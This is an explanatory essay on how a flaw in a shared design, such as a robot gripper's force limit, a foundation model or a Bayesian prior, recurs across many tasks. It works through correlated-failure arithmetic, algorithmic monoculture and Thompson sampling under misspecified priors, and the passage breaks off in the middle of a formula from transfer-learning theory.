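# Amortized misspecification: how one flaw in a shared body, sensor suite or prior recurs across many tasks

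## What a shared design is and how it can be wrong

Engineers have to express what they want a robot or an AI system to do in a form the machine can use. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, that form is usually a task reward, a numerical score for how well the system is doing on one particular task. Rewards rarely capture everything their designers wanted. Misspecification is the general term for a gap between what a design encodes and either what its designers wanted or what is true of the world.

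Rewards are only part of a robot's specification. A robot also has a body, which determines how it can move and how hard it can push, and a sensor suite, such as cameras, microphones and force sensors, which detects its surroundings. It usually has a prior as well, which is what it assumes before it sees data from a task. The prior can be a probability distribution, as in Bayesian statistics, or the weights a neural network learned in earlier training. A shared design is a body, sensor suite or prior that designers make once and reuse for many tasks. Reuse spreads the design effort over all of those tasks, but it can also spread a mistake across them, which is called amortized misspecification.

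### One force limit or twenty penalties

Take a household robot with 20 tasks. It loads the dishwasher, folds laundry, picks toys up off the floor, hands people their glasses, and so on. In none of these tasks should it squeeze anyone's hand too hard. Its designers can write that requirement into each reward separately, so that the reward for task $i$ is

$$r_i = g_i - \lambda_i \max(0,\, F - L_i)$$

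where $g_i$ measures progress on the task, $F$ is the force at the gripper, $L_i$ is the force at which the penalty begins, and $\lambda_i$ sets how heavily excess force counts. Twenty tasks mean twenty thresholds and twenty weights, and each pair can go wrong in its own way. A weight that is too small does damage even if the threshold is right, because the robot then scores better by squeezing hard and finishing the job than by letting go.

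Alternatively, the designers can build the limit into the gripper, with a slipping clutch or a cap on the motor current, so that the fingers cannot close with more than $L$ newtons of force, regardless of the reward. The designers then have to set only one number instead of forty.

In accounting, amortization means spreading a one-off cost over the uses it serves. If the gripper limit costs $C$ to design and test, the cost per task is $C/20$ for the 20 tasks, and a twenty-first task gets the same protection at almost no extra cost. The team can also test one limit far more thoroughly than it could test 20 penalties. This is a strong argument for sharing the limit, provided the limit is set correctly.

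ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets a maximum force for each region of the body. For hands and fingers it is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, according to the table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the limits come from a University of Mainz project that pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, describe weaker evidence for the number. They report that the Mainz data support only the pressure limits for fairly sharp contacts, and that the limits for blunt surfaces are preliminary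 estimates from the literature. Their own tests on 112 people found that pain thresholds differ between men and women in some body regions, so a single limit already fits some adults better than others.

The Mainz study tested no children, and a designer of home robots could not easily have looked up a better figure. When ISO (2014) published ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, it noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. According to ISO, a replacement for that standard was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. In the meantime, a team might plausibly borrow the industrial value.

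Suppose the robot is now in a home with an infant whose hand can tolerate 35 newtons, a quarter of the adult force (a figure invented for this example). The gripper works exactly as its designers intended, but it is wrong in all 20 tasks. No reward corrects the error, because the designers left force out of the rewards once the gripper limited it.

The error also reaches tasks in which the robot grips nothing. A designer who follows ISO/TS 15066 uses the force limit to work out how fast the arm may move near people. The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being human tissue, and asks how fast the robot can be going before the spring's peak force passes the limit. In the derivation that Zanella and colleagues set out, the answer is

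$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}\;\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

with $m_R$ the effective mass of the robot, $m_H$ that of the body part it hits, and $k$ the stiffness of the tissue. For hands and fingers the specification gives 0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre. It allows at least twice the usual force in impacts shorter than half a second, so $F_{\max}$ is 280 newtons here. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms may then move at about 1.4 metres per second. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so if the infant can bear only a quarter of the force and everything else stays fixed, the arm should have been moving at about 0.36. It is four times too fast while it wipes the table.

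A flaw present in 20 tasks may not cause harm in all of them. The robot may load the dishwasher at night, when the infant is asleep. Folding laundry may take 10 newtons, and the robot may never squeeze harder than that, since the limit only sets a maximum. How many tasks fail depends on how often each one brings a small hand within reach and how much force the robot uses when that happens.

This also makes the flaw hard to find by counting accidents. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger when he made his move before it had finished taking one of his pieces. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the robot had played many previous matches without incident, according to the BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open*. His remark does not settle whether a force limit was at fault, but it illustrates why a clean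 record is limited evidence of safety, because the record covers only the hands and movements that came up in those matches.

The industrial standard has partly moved away from the idea of a body that is safe for every use. Zanella and colleagues report that under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, engineers can no longer validate a robot itself as collaborative, only an application. One reason to validate each application is that a gripper or tool can reduce the contact area. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same 140 newtons over half the area produces twice the pressure, and a force that was safe with one tool may hurt an adult with another. Checking each application gives up part of the saving that made the shared limit attractive. The revision nevertheless kept the shared contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

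### Biases, blind spots and unsafe affordances

An affordance is an action or effect that a body makes possible, whether or not any task calls for it. The wrong force limit gives the robot an unsafe affordance, the ability to crush an infant's fingers, although none of its 20 tasks involves crushing anything. A shared design can also have a bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, as when the gripper's force sensor reads 20% low in every grip. A blind spot is something the design cannot detect at all. For example, if the gripper has touch sensors only at its fingertips, it gets no signal from a hand caught further in.

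These flaws differ in how they can be repaired. If someone measures the bias, the software for each task can correct it by multiplying the reading by 1.25. Later processing cannot recover a touch that the sensors missed, though a second sensor might detect it. An unsafe affordance does no harm as long as the robot never uses it, but then someone has to ensure that in every task, which is the work the built-in limit was supposed to save.

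Priors can also contain biases and gaps. A vision network trained mostly on images of adult hands may fail to recognise an infant's fist as a hand, and this error affects every task that relies on the network.

### The 2021 Stanford report and its successors

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report with more than 100 contributors, gave the worry its present form in machine learning. A foundation model, or pretrained model, is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on data from one task. The report describes the history of the field as a growing homogenization. Many applications came to share a learning algorithm with early machine learning, a network architecture with deep learning, and the trained network itself with foundation models. By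 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" warns in its abstract that all the adapted models downstream inherit the foundation model's defects. It compares such a defect to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many cars or aircraft. One of its examples is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text, which classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. The paper conjectures, without an experiment, that CLIP's features would remain sensitive to text if a developer used them for facial recognition, a purely visual task, and that a person might then evade the system by wearing clothes with text printed on them. A sensitivity that made sense in pretraining would then carry over to a task where it isn't useful.

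The same report contains the case for sharing. Its chapter on security likens a foundation model to an operating system. Because so many applications depend on it, it is a prime target for attack, but its makers can also spend far more on protecting it than the makers of any one application could. Bommasani and colleagues call it a security "choke point", and cite evidence that a model trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to fool it) can keep that resistance when developers adapt it to other tasks. A few months later, two of the contributors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, wrote in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that centralization lets researchers "concentrate and amortize" their efforts on robustness and bias, but also turns the few shared models into single points of failure.

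Sharing has another potential advantage, which comes up in the report's discussion of professional norms. A developer who finds a fault in an adapted model may think it is peculiar to that application. If many developers send their findings back, the makers of the foundation model can recognise a single defect and repair it at the source. The household robot's makers, for example, could connect a finger pinched during the laundry with a bruise during the tidying-up, and change one clutch. According to the report, developers in 2021 had no automatic way to send such findings to a foundation model's makers.

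Later work mostly discusses the problem under other names. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, who all rely on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is the more accurate choice for each member alone. It can happen without the kind of unexpected shock that ruins a field planted with one crop, which the word monoculture brings to mind. Their setting differs from a robot with 20 tasks because it involves several organisations choosing among the same candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against concluding that monoculture is bad from a quick analogy with agriculture, and doubts that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. The term that best fits the gripper is common-cause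 failure, which reliability engineers use when a single fault makes several systems fail.

### The claim and its two halves

The worry about shared designs rests on a comparison with separate rewards. A flaw in a shared design is supposed to cause correlated failures, meaning that the tasks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Separate rewards also contain errors, probably more of them, but those errors are supposed to be independent, so a bad penalty in the laundry task doesn't change the chance of a bad penalty in the dishwasher task. How much this difference matters depends on the probabilities involved and on whether both claims are true.

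The first half needs evidence that shared flaws survive adaptation and cause failures in the same cases. The Stanford report is less certain of this than its abstract suggests. Its chapter on ethics calls for more research on whether training on similar data leads to uniform failures in adapted models, acknowledges that developers can remove a behaviour during each adaptation, and states that "homogenization is not inevitable". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early test using systems built on CLIP and on the language model RoBERTa, gave mixed results. Sharing a foundation model did not always make outcomes more alike, which surprised the researchers, and the method of adaptation made a large difference. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) still calls the link between shared components and shared failures a "component sharing hypothesis", which seems the right term.

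The second half gets less scrutiny, perhaps because separate things look independent. But suppose the designers of the household robot had written 20 penalties instead. Someone would still have to set 20 thresholds, and the obvious way is to copy 140 newtons from ISO/TS 15066 into each one. The infant would be no safer than before, and fixing the error would mean changing 20 thresholds instead of replacing one clutch.

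## One common flaw against many separate ones: the arithmetic

Suppose the designers of the household robot manage to write 20 penalties whose errors are independent, and each task has a 1% chance of failing because of an error in its own penalty. Suppose also that a single shared limit would have a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case all 20 tasks would fail. Either way, the expected number of failed tasks is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

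The failures are distributed differently, though. With separate penalties, the chance that at least one task fails is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%, and the chance that all of them fail is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. With the shared limit, both chances are 1%. A robot with the shared design is therefore more likely to succeed at every task (99% against 81.8%), but also far more likely to fail at all of them.

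The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected number of failures, is $20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.198$ for the separate penalties and $20^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 3.96$ for the shared limit. The gap widens as the number of tasks grows. With 2,000 tasks, separate designs would nearly always produce between 5 and 35 failures, which a maker could plan for, while a single shared design would produce either 0 or 2,000.

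### Flaws that cause only some failures

A real flaw rarely affects every task, as with the robot that loads the dishwasher while the infant is asleep. To extend the model to allow for this, let $q$ be the probability that the shared design has a flaw, and $s$ the probability that such a flaw makes any given task fail. Given the flaw, tasks fail independently.

A single task then fails with probability $qs$, and two given tasks both fail with probability $qs^2$. If they were independent, they would both fail with probability $(qs)^2$. The difference between these is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of a single task, $qs(1-qs)$, gives the correlation between two tasks:

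$$\text{corr} = \frac{qs^2 - q^2s^2}{qs(1-qs)} = \frac{s(1-q)}{1-qs}$$

When flaws are rare, the correlation is close to $s$. Better testing of the shared design lowers $q$, which makes failures rarer but barely changes the correlation. To lower the correlation, designers have to reduce $s$, for example by adding a separate check to each task.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually use a simpler model. They assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables all the components together, and that the rest are independent. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, this beta-factor model became the standard choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

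With $\beta = 0.1$, each household task's 1% chance of failure splits into a 0.1% chance of an event that stops all 20 tasks and a 0.9% chance of an error specific to that task. The chance that at least one task fails is $1 - 0.999 \times 0.991^{20}$, or 16.6%, slightly below the figure for full independence. But the chance that all 20 fail rises from $10^{-40}$ to one in a thousand, even though nine tenths of each task's failures still come from errors specific to that task.

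A lecture example from Zio (2025) makes the same point about backup parts. If each part fails with probability 0.2 and the system works as long as one part does, 15 parts in parallel have about a $0.3 \times 10^{-10}$ chance of all failing. But if they all draw on one power supply that fails with probability $10^{-5}$, the system is about 300,000 times more likely to stop because the supply fails than because all 15 parts do, so adding a sixteenth part would barely help.

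The table compares five ways in which 20 tasks can each have a failure chance of about 1%.

| Source of the failures | Correlation | At least one fails | All 20 fail | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 18.2% | $10^{-40}$ | 0.198 |
| Shared flaw, $q$ = 10%, $s$ = 10% | 0.09 | 8.8% | $10^{-21}$ | 0.54 |
| Beta factor, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 16.6% | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| Shared flaw, $q$ = 2%, $s$ = 50% | 0.49 | 2.0% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 2.06 |
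| Shared flaw, $q$ = 1%, $s$ = 100% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.96 |

Two of these cases have almost the same correlation, about 0.1, and almost the same variance, but total failure is practically impossible in one and happens once in a thousand times in the other. The correlation between pairs of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the risk that every task fails, and anyone who cares about that risk has to estimate it directly. *Picking on the Same Person* does this with the ratio of how often all systems fail the same person to how often they would by chance.

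### Which failures matter most

Whether sharing is safer depends on what people stand to lose. If one crushed finger in any task would be a disaster, the owner should care about the chance that at least one task fails. With separate penalties, that chance is 18.2%, so a shared limit would be safer even if it were 18 times more likely to be wrong than any one penalty.

A disabled owner may depend on the robot for meals, medicine and getting out of bed. She can manage for a week without clean laundry, but she can't manage if the makers have to switch the robot off because none of its tasks is safe. The worst outcome for her is having nothing left to fall back on, and sharing makes that far more likely.

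Most cases involve some of each kind of loss. Let each failed task cost $L$, and let there be an extra cost $C$ if all $n$ tasks fail. Separate designs that each fail with probability $r$ have an expected cost of $nrL + r^nC$. A shared design that is flawed with probability $q$, and whose flaw stops every task, has an expected cost of $q(nL + C)$. Since $r^n$ is tiny, sharing wins when, approximately,

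$$q < r\,\frac{nL}{nL + C}$$

If $C$ is zero, the shared design only has to be less likely to be flawed than a single separate one. With $n = 20$, $L = 1$ and $C = 180$, the loss when all 20 fail together is 200, ten times the total from 20 single failures. The shared design must then be less than a tenth as likely to be flawed as a separate one, so if $r$ is 1%, $q$ must be below 0.1%.

This condition is too hard on sharing if the separate designs also have errors in common. Twenty penalties with thresholds copied from one standard clearly do, and when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program independently in the 1980s, the versions failed together more often than independence predicts. If a fraction $\beta$ of the separate failures has a common cause, the separate designs cost about $r(nL + \beta C)$, and the condition becomes

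$$q < r\,\frac{nL + \beta C}{nL + C}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the other numbers unchanged, the shared design only has to be about five times less likely to be flawed. At $\beta = 1$ the requirement disappears, because the separate designs also fail together.

The condition also assumes that a flaw stops every task. If a flaw has a 50% chance of stopping each one, all 20 fail in only about one in a million flawed designs, and $C$ hardly matters. But the disabled owner would be in trouble long before the twentieth failure. Suppose $C$ applies once ten tasks have failed. A flaw then leads to $C$ 59% of the time, and $q$ has to be below about $0.17r$. So sharing can still be the more dangerous choice when total failure is practically impossible, if losing half the tasks is bad enough.

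### Effort and discovery

One main reason to think a shared design could meet a condition like this is that its makers can put more effort into it.

It's easy to overestimate how much extra testing helps. As a rough model, suppose a new limit or penalty has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each week of testing has an even chance of catching the error. A team with 20 weeks can spend one week on each of 20 penalties or all 20 weeks on one shared limit. Each penalty would then have a 5% chance of still being wrong, and the shared limit would have a chance of about one in ten million. Under this model, sharing would clearly be better.

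But the tests can't catch some errors. Trying the gripper on adult volunteers for another ten weeks won't reveal that it is wrong for infants. If a fifth of the possible errors are of this kind, the penalties end up at 6% and the shared limit at 2%. The shared limit is then three times better, but the disabled owner needs it to be ten times better. To reach that by testing alone, the team would need tests that can catch about 95% of the possible errors. These numbers are invented, but past a certain amount of effort, further hours of testing seem to add very little, and the result depends on the range of things the tests cover.

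The other reason is that people find a shared flaw sooner. If each task has a 0.5% chance per month of revealing the flaw, 20 tasks together have a monthly chance of $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or 9.5%. The average wait falls from 200 months, nearly 17 years, to about ten and a half months. This assumes that the tasks reveal the flaw independently and that someone collects the reports and recognises that they share a single cause.

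Early discovery also changes the losses. Suppose every flaw causes one injury and the makers repair it immediately afterwards. The expected number of injuries is then $nr$ for separate designs, because each flaw has to hurt someone before anyone finds it. For the shared design it is $q$, because the makers fix the flaw before it can reach the other tasks, so a shared flaw does about as much harm as one separate flaw. Sharing therefore causes fewer expected injuries whenever $q$ is less than $nr$, which means the shared limit could be up to 20 times as likely to be wrong as a single penalty.

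The discovery argument depends on the failures being spread out in time. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson explain that hardware failures with a common cause in nuclear reactors often occur at different times, which is partly how safety systems had been able to deal with them. But identical software in identical backup systems can fail simultaneously. If the flaw shows up everywhere on the same day, the makers learn of it only after it has done all its damage, and the large cost $C$ applies again. I therefore expect the discovery argument to be much stronger for a badly set gripper than for a software fault that a particular date triggers in every robot.

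### When a better shared ranking makes everyone worse off

So far, a shared design does harm only if it has a flaw. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring result, ordinary noise is enough for the shared algorithm to do harm, even though it is less noisy than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but two firms that use it get the same ranking, while two human evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. Total welfare is the sum of the true values of the two people hired.

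The theorem needs two conditions. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is better on average than its second. The firm that hires second therefore does better with a new ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The second condition is that this firm does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

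The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm prefers its own human evaluator because a second opinion is valuable. As the algorithm gradually improves, the firm reaches a point where it is indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does exactly as well as it would with a human evaluator against a rival using the algorithm. By the condition on rivals, a firm with a human evaluator does worse against that rival than against one that also uses a human, so both firms would be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm is then very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the loss remains. A much more accurate algorithm removes the loss because its accuracy outweighs the value of a second opinion.

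The effect can be small. In one example with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm, and in another with three firms, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect also depends on the kind of noise. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a weighted random draw from the remaining candidates, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another common type of noise, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

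Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, total welfare is at least half of the best the firms could achieve, for any number of firms and sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) The result assumes that candidates' values are non-negative and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate the ranking assumption without limit, there is no bound on the welfare loss.

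This exception matters here because the bound covers only noise, and a shared misspecification is often a bias. A biased ranking can violate the requirement by consistently placing some good candidates below worse ones. An independent judgment is valuable in a robot's tasks, as it is in hiring. If a vision network fails to recognise an infant's fist, running the same network on the same image again does not help.

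### How much independence one dataset can provide

Models usually need new data to make independent judgments, and new data costs money. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines how well a developer can avoid shared errors using a single dataset. Suppose someone applies for a loan at $k$ banks, each with its own model for accepting or rejecting applicants. The developer must produce $k$ models that are each accurate, while keeping down the chance that all of them are wrong about the same applicant.

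Let $e$ be the chance that one trained model is wrong about a particular applicant. If all $k$ banks use copies of one model, the chance that they are all wrong is also $e$. If each bank trains its model on an independent dataset, the chance is $e^k$. For five banks and an $e$ of 5%, the chance is 5% with a shared model and about 3 in 10 million with separate ones.

Between these extremes, the developer can train $k$ times on the same data with different random choices, such as a different random starting point. This helps if the errors come from the random choices, and does little if they come from the data. The paper's main theorem separates the two with a property called pointwise replicability. A training method has this property at level $\rho$ if, with its random choices held fixed, two datasets drawn from the same source lead to the same prediction about any given applicant with probability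 at least $1 - \rho$. As long as $e$ is below one half, then for at least a fraction $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$ of datasets,

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ models are wrong}) \le (2e + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With $e$ at 5%, five models and $\rho$ at one in ten thousand, the bound is about 1.6 in 100,000, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. For the rest, there is no guarantee, however many models the developer trains. Strong replicability also requires a lot of data, with the amount growing roughly with $1/\rho^2$. The paper concludes that it is usually more efficient to collect $k$ times as much data and train each model on its own share, unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason.

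Errors that come from the data are harder to remove. The paper proves that in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint error to $\gamma$ takes a dataset larger by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$, because a rare group may be missing from the sample, and then all the models can be wrong about its members. A group that makes up 1% of the population is absent from 300 random examples about 5% of the time, and from 600 about 0.24%.

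That remedy assumes random sampling from the whole population. More data of the same kind reduces gaps that arise by chance, but not those created by deliberate exclusions. The Mainz pain study tested only adults, so ten times as many volunteers would still have included no infants.

Several of the paper's results assume no misspecification, meaning that some rule the models can learn is exactly right. Without that assumption, according to the paper, models trained on separate data may make errors on different inputs or on the same ones, and which of these happens can't be determined from each model's accuracy alone. Training on separate datasets won't make the errors independent if all the models are misspecified in the same way.

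An appendix extends the analysis to models that share a pretrained network, and the result matches the $q$ and $s$ model above. If the shared network is flawed with probability $q$ and a flaw makes each adapted model fail with probability $s$, all $k$ models fail with probability $qs^k$. With separately pretrained networks, the probability would be $(qs)^k$. If $q$ is 2% and $s$ is 50%, two adapted models fail together 0.5% of the time instead of 0.01%, or 50 times as often. The paper adds that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair a blind spot in the shared network.

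## A wrong prior reused over many short tasks

The arithmetic so far takes the harm from a shared flaw as given. When the shared design is a Bayesian prior, theorists can use the size of the error to calculate the harm, which depends heavily on how long each task lasts.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that recommends articles to new visitors. The site has only a few chances to recommend something before each visitor leaves. If it starts every visit with the same wrong prior about what visitors like, each visit may be too short to correct it.

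### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a common way of choosing actions from a prior. It dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, and Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe uses in recommendation, shortest-path problems and reinforcement learning. Researchers call the available actions arms, after the lever of a slot machine. In each round, the learner does the following:

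1. It draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, which at the start of a task are the prior.
2. It picks the arm that would pay most in that world.
3. It observes the reward and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

A learner that gives an arm a 30% chance of being the best therefore picks it 30% of the time. It experiments a lot while it is unsure and less as evidence builds up. It never picks an arm it has ruled out as the best with certainty.

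### The cost of a small error

Simchowitz and colleagues measure the error in a prior by its total variation distance, $\varepsilon$, from the true prior. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 30% of visitors prefer sport, the site's prior puts that share between 29% and 31%, and its probability for any other event is also within one percentage point of the true value.

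Let $H$ be the horizon, meaning the number of rounds in a task, and let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, compared with Thompson sampling from the true prior, the expected loss per task is at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

With $H = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the learner loses up to 2 of the 10 points available in a task. Over 1,000 tasks with the same prior, it loses up to 2,000 of 10,000 points.

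The proof shows where the factor of $H^2$ comes from. In each round, a learner with the wrong prior acts differently from one with the right prior only to the extent that their current beliefs differ. Data can sometimes magnify a small difference in beliefs, but the distance between them is at most $2\varepsilon$ on average over the data that the tasks produce. The chance that the two learners have acted differently at some point in $H$ rounds is then at most $2H\varepsilon$. Once they have, the learner with the wrong prior can lose at most $B$ in each of $H$ rounds, which gives the second factor of $H$.

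Some methods are less stable. A learner that always picked a certain arm if its prior gave that arm any chance of being best would change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior. For methods that base each choice on $n$ draws from their beliefs instead of one, the bound is $n$ times as large.

The loss of 2 points is an upper bound, and most errors of this size probably cause a much smaller loss. But Simchowitz and colleagues also construct a case in which a small error causes a large loss. One of a very large number of ordinary arms gives a high reward. An extra arm is the best choice in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks, but its reward always reveals which ordinary arm is the good one. A Thompson sampler with the true prior tries the extra arm with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, and once it has done so, it gets almost the maximum reward for the rest of the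 task. The wrong prior assigns zero probability to the extra arm being best, so the learner never tries it and has to search the others one by one. With ten rounds and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the formula in their appendix gives a loss of at least about 0.3 points per task, if there are enough arms.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the upper bound is uninformative beyond $H = 50$, because $2H^2\varepsilon$ then exceeds $H$, the most the learner could lose. Long tasks can still go well, because the data can correct the prior if it gives the truth some weight. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, show for a simple case that when the prior is poor, the total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with always picking the best arm, grows at worst with $\sqrt{T/p}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the truth. The bound on the loss per round therefore shrinks as the task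 goes on. If $p$ falls to a quarter of its value, a task four times as long has the same bound on the loss per round. At $p = 0$, the formula sets no limit on the loss.

A thousand tasks of ten rounds contain as many rounds as one task of 10,000. But in the short tasks, the learner goes back to the prior after every tenth round and discards any evidence it had gathered against the prior.

### An error that the data never reveal

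Suppose each task is a two-armed bandit. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 1 in every round of 80% of tasks, and 0 in every round of the rest. The shared prior assigns zero probability to B giving any reward.

A Thompson sampler with this prior picks A every time and earns 5 points in a ten-round task. A learner that tries B first would earn 10 points in 80% of tasks. In the rest, it would get nothing in the first round, switch to A and earn 4.5. This learner averages $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 8.9$ points, so the wrong prior lowers the score by 3.9 points per task, or 3,900 over 1,000 tasks.

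The learner also never gathers evidence of the error. Arm A gives exactly the reward the prior predicts, so the learner's beliefs don't change. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very similar pair of arms in one of their proofs, where a learner whose prior assigns probability 1 to B giving no reward never picks B.

Giving the truth even a little weight makes a large difference only if the tasks are long. The table shows average points per task for three priors.

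| Prior chance that B pays | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 500 |
| 1% | 5.2 | 860 |
| 80% (correct) | 8.8 | 900 |

At 1%, the learner first tries B after about 100 rounds on average. In a task of 1,000 rounds, it loses less than 5% of the points to that delay. In a ten-round task, it usually doesn't try B at all.

Unlike with the household robot's force limit, running more tasks doesn't expose the error sooner, because no task can reveal it.

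Even with the correct prior, a learner may not collect useful evidence. In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues ran a Thompson sampler with the true prior on 20 arms. Four of the arms could quickly identify which of 16 possible tasks the sampler was facing, but it never picked them because their rewards were always low. A method that looks one step ahead and accounts for the value of information did pick them, and it collected much more reward.

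### Re-estimating the prior from many tasks

A good reply to the two-arm example is that the tasks share a prior, so a learner can pool data from all of them to find out what that prior should have been. This is a form of meta-learning, which uses experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones better.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a general procedure in which the learner ignores its prior during the first batch of tasks and tries the arms on a fixed or random schedule. It then estimates the true prior from the rewards and uses that estimate in all later tasks. If rewards are random, it has to try arms at least twice within a task. One try per task reveals only an arm's average reward across tasks, which is the same for an arm that gives a reward half the time in every task and an arm that always gives one in half the tasks and never in the others.

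In the two-arm example, one try per task is enough, because B gives the same reward in every round of a task. Suppose the learner has to try B once in each of the first 50 tasks. If B never gave a reward, these trials would lose the learner 25 points. In fact B gives a reward in about 40 of them, so the learner finds that the rate is close to 80%. It can then earn about 3.8 more points in each of the remaining 950 tasks.

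*Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update* (Peleg, Pearl and Meir, 2022) compares a learner that keeps the same wrong prior across tasks with one that keeps re-estimating it. The first learner's total loss from not knowing the true prior grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The paper's bound on this loss for the second learner grows only with the square root of that number, so the bound roughly doubles when the number of tasks quadruples.

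These results require many tasks drawn from the same distribution. In the procedure of Simchowitz and colleagues, halving the error in the estimated prior takes four times as many tasks. If the learner also has to estimate how the arms' rewards are correlated, doubling the number of arms can require sixteen times as many tasks.

The learner also has to try actions that look bad under its prior. Peleg and colleagues require random actions at the start of each task, and they make the estimated prior wider than the true one so that the learner doesn't stop exploring too early. They also assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) priors with some spread in every direction. Such priors give every possibility some weight, so the trap in the two-arm example can't arise in its pure form. Random trials do little harm on a news site, but a household robot could injure an infant if it used trial and error to learn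 how hard it may squeeze the child's hand.

Finally, the learner's assumptions about the prior have to be roughly right. *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, a method from 2021, treats the prior as unknown and drawn from a known "meta-prior". *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) gives film recommendation as an application, with each new user as a task. But the meta-prior can also be wrong, and *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025), which extends learned priors to reinforcement learning over several steps, notes that earlier work had found Thompson sampling sensitive to such errors. If the meta-prior rules out every prior under which B is worth choosing, the learner still has the original problem.

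A simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues shows a milder version of this problem. Six arms fell into two groups of three, and the arms within a group tended to be good or bad together. Learners that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon overtook one that kept a wrong prior. But one of them estimated only each arm's average reward and assumed that the arms were unrelated. Because it ignored the correlations, pooling more tasks didn't remove its error, and it levelled off well below the learner that estimated them too. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, the learner that estimated the correlations came close to matching one given the true prior.

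### Errors in a shared representation

Modern systems often share a representation across tasks. A representation is a function that turns raw input, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of useful numbers. Each task then needs only a small final step to turn those numbers into an answer.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study a learner that estimates the representation from a set of training tasks, fixes it, and then learns the final step for a new task from $m$ examples. In typical cases, their bound on the extra error in the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, has the form

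$$d + \frac{c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

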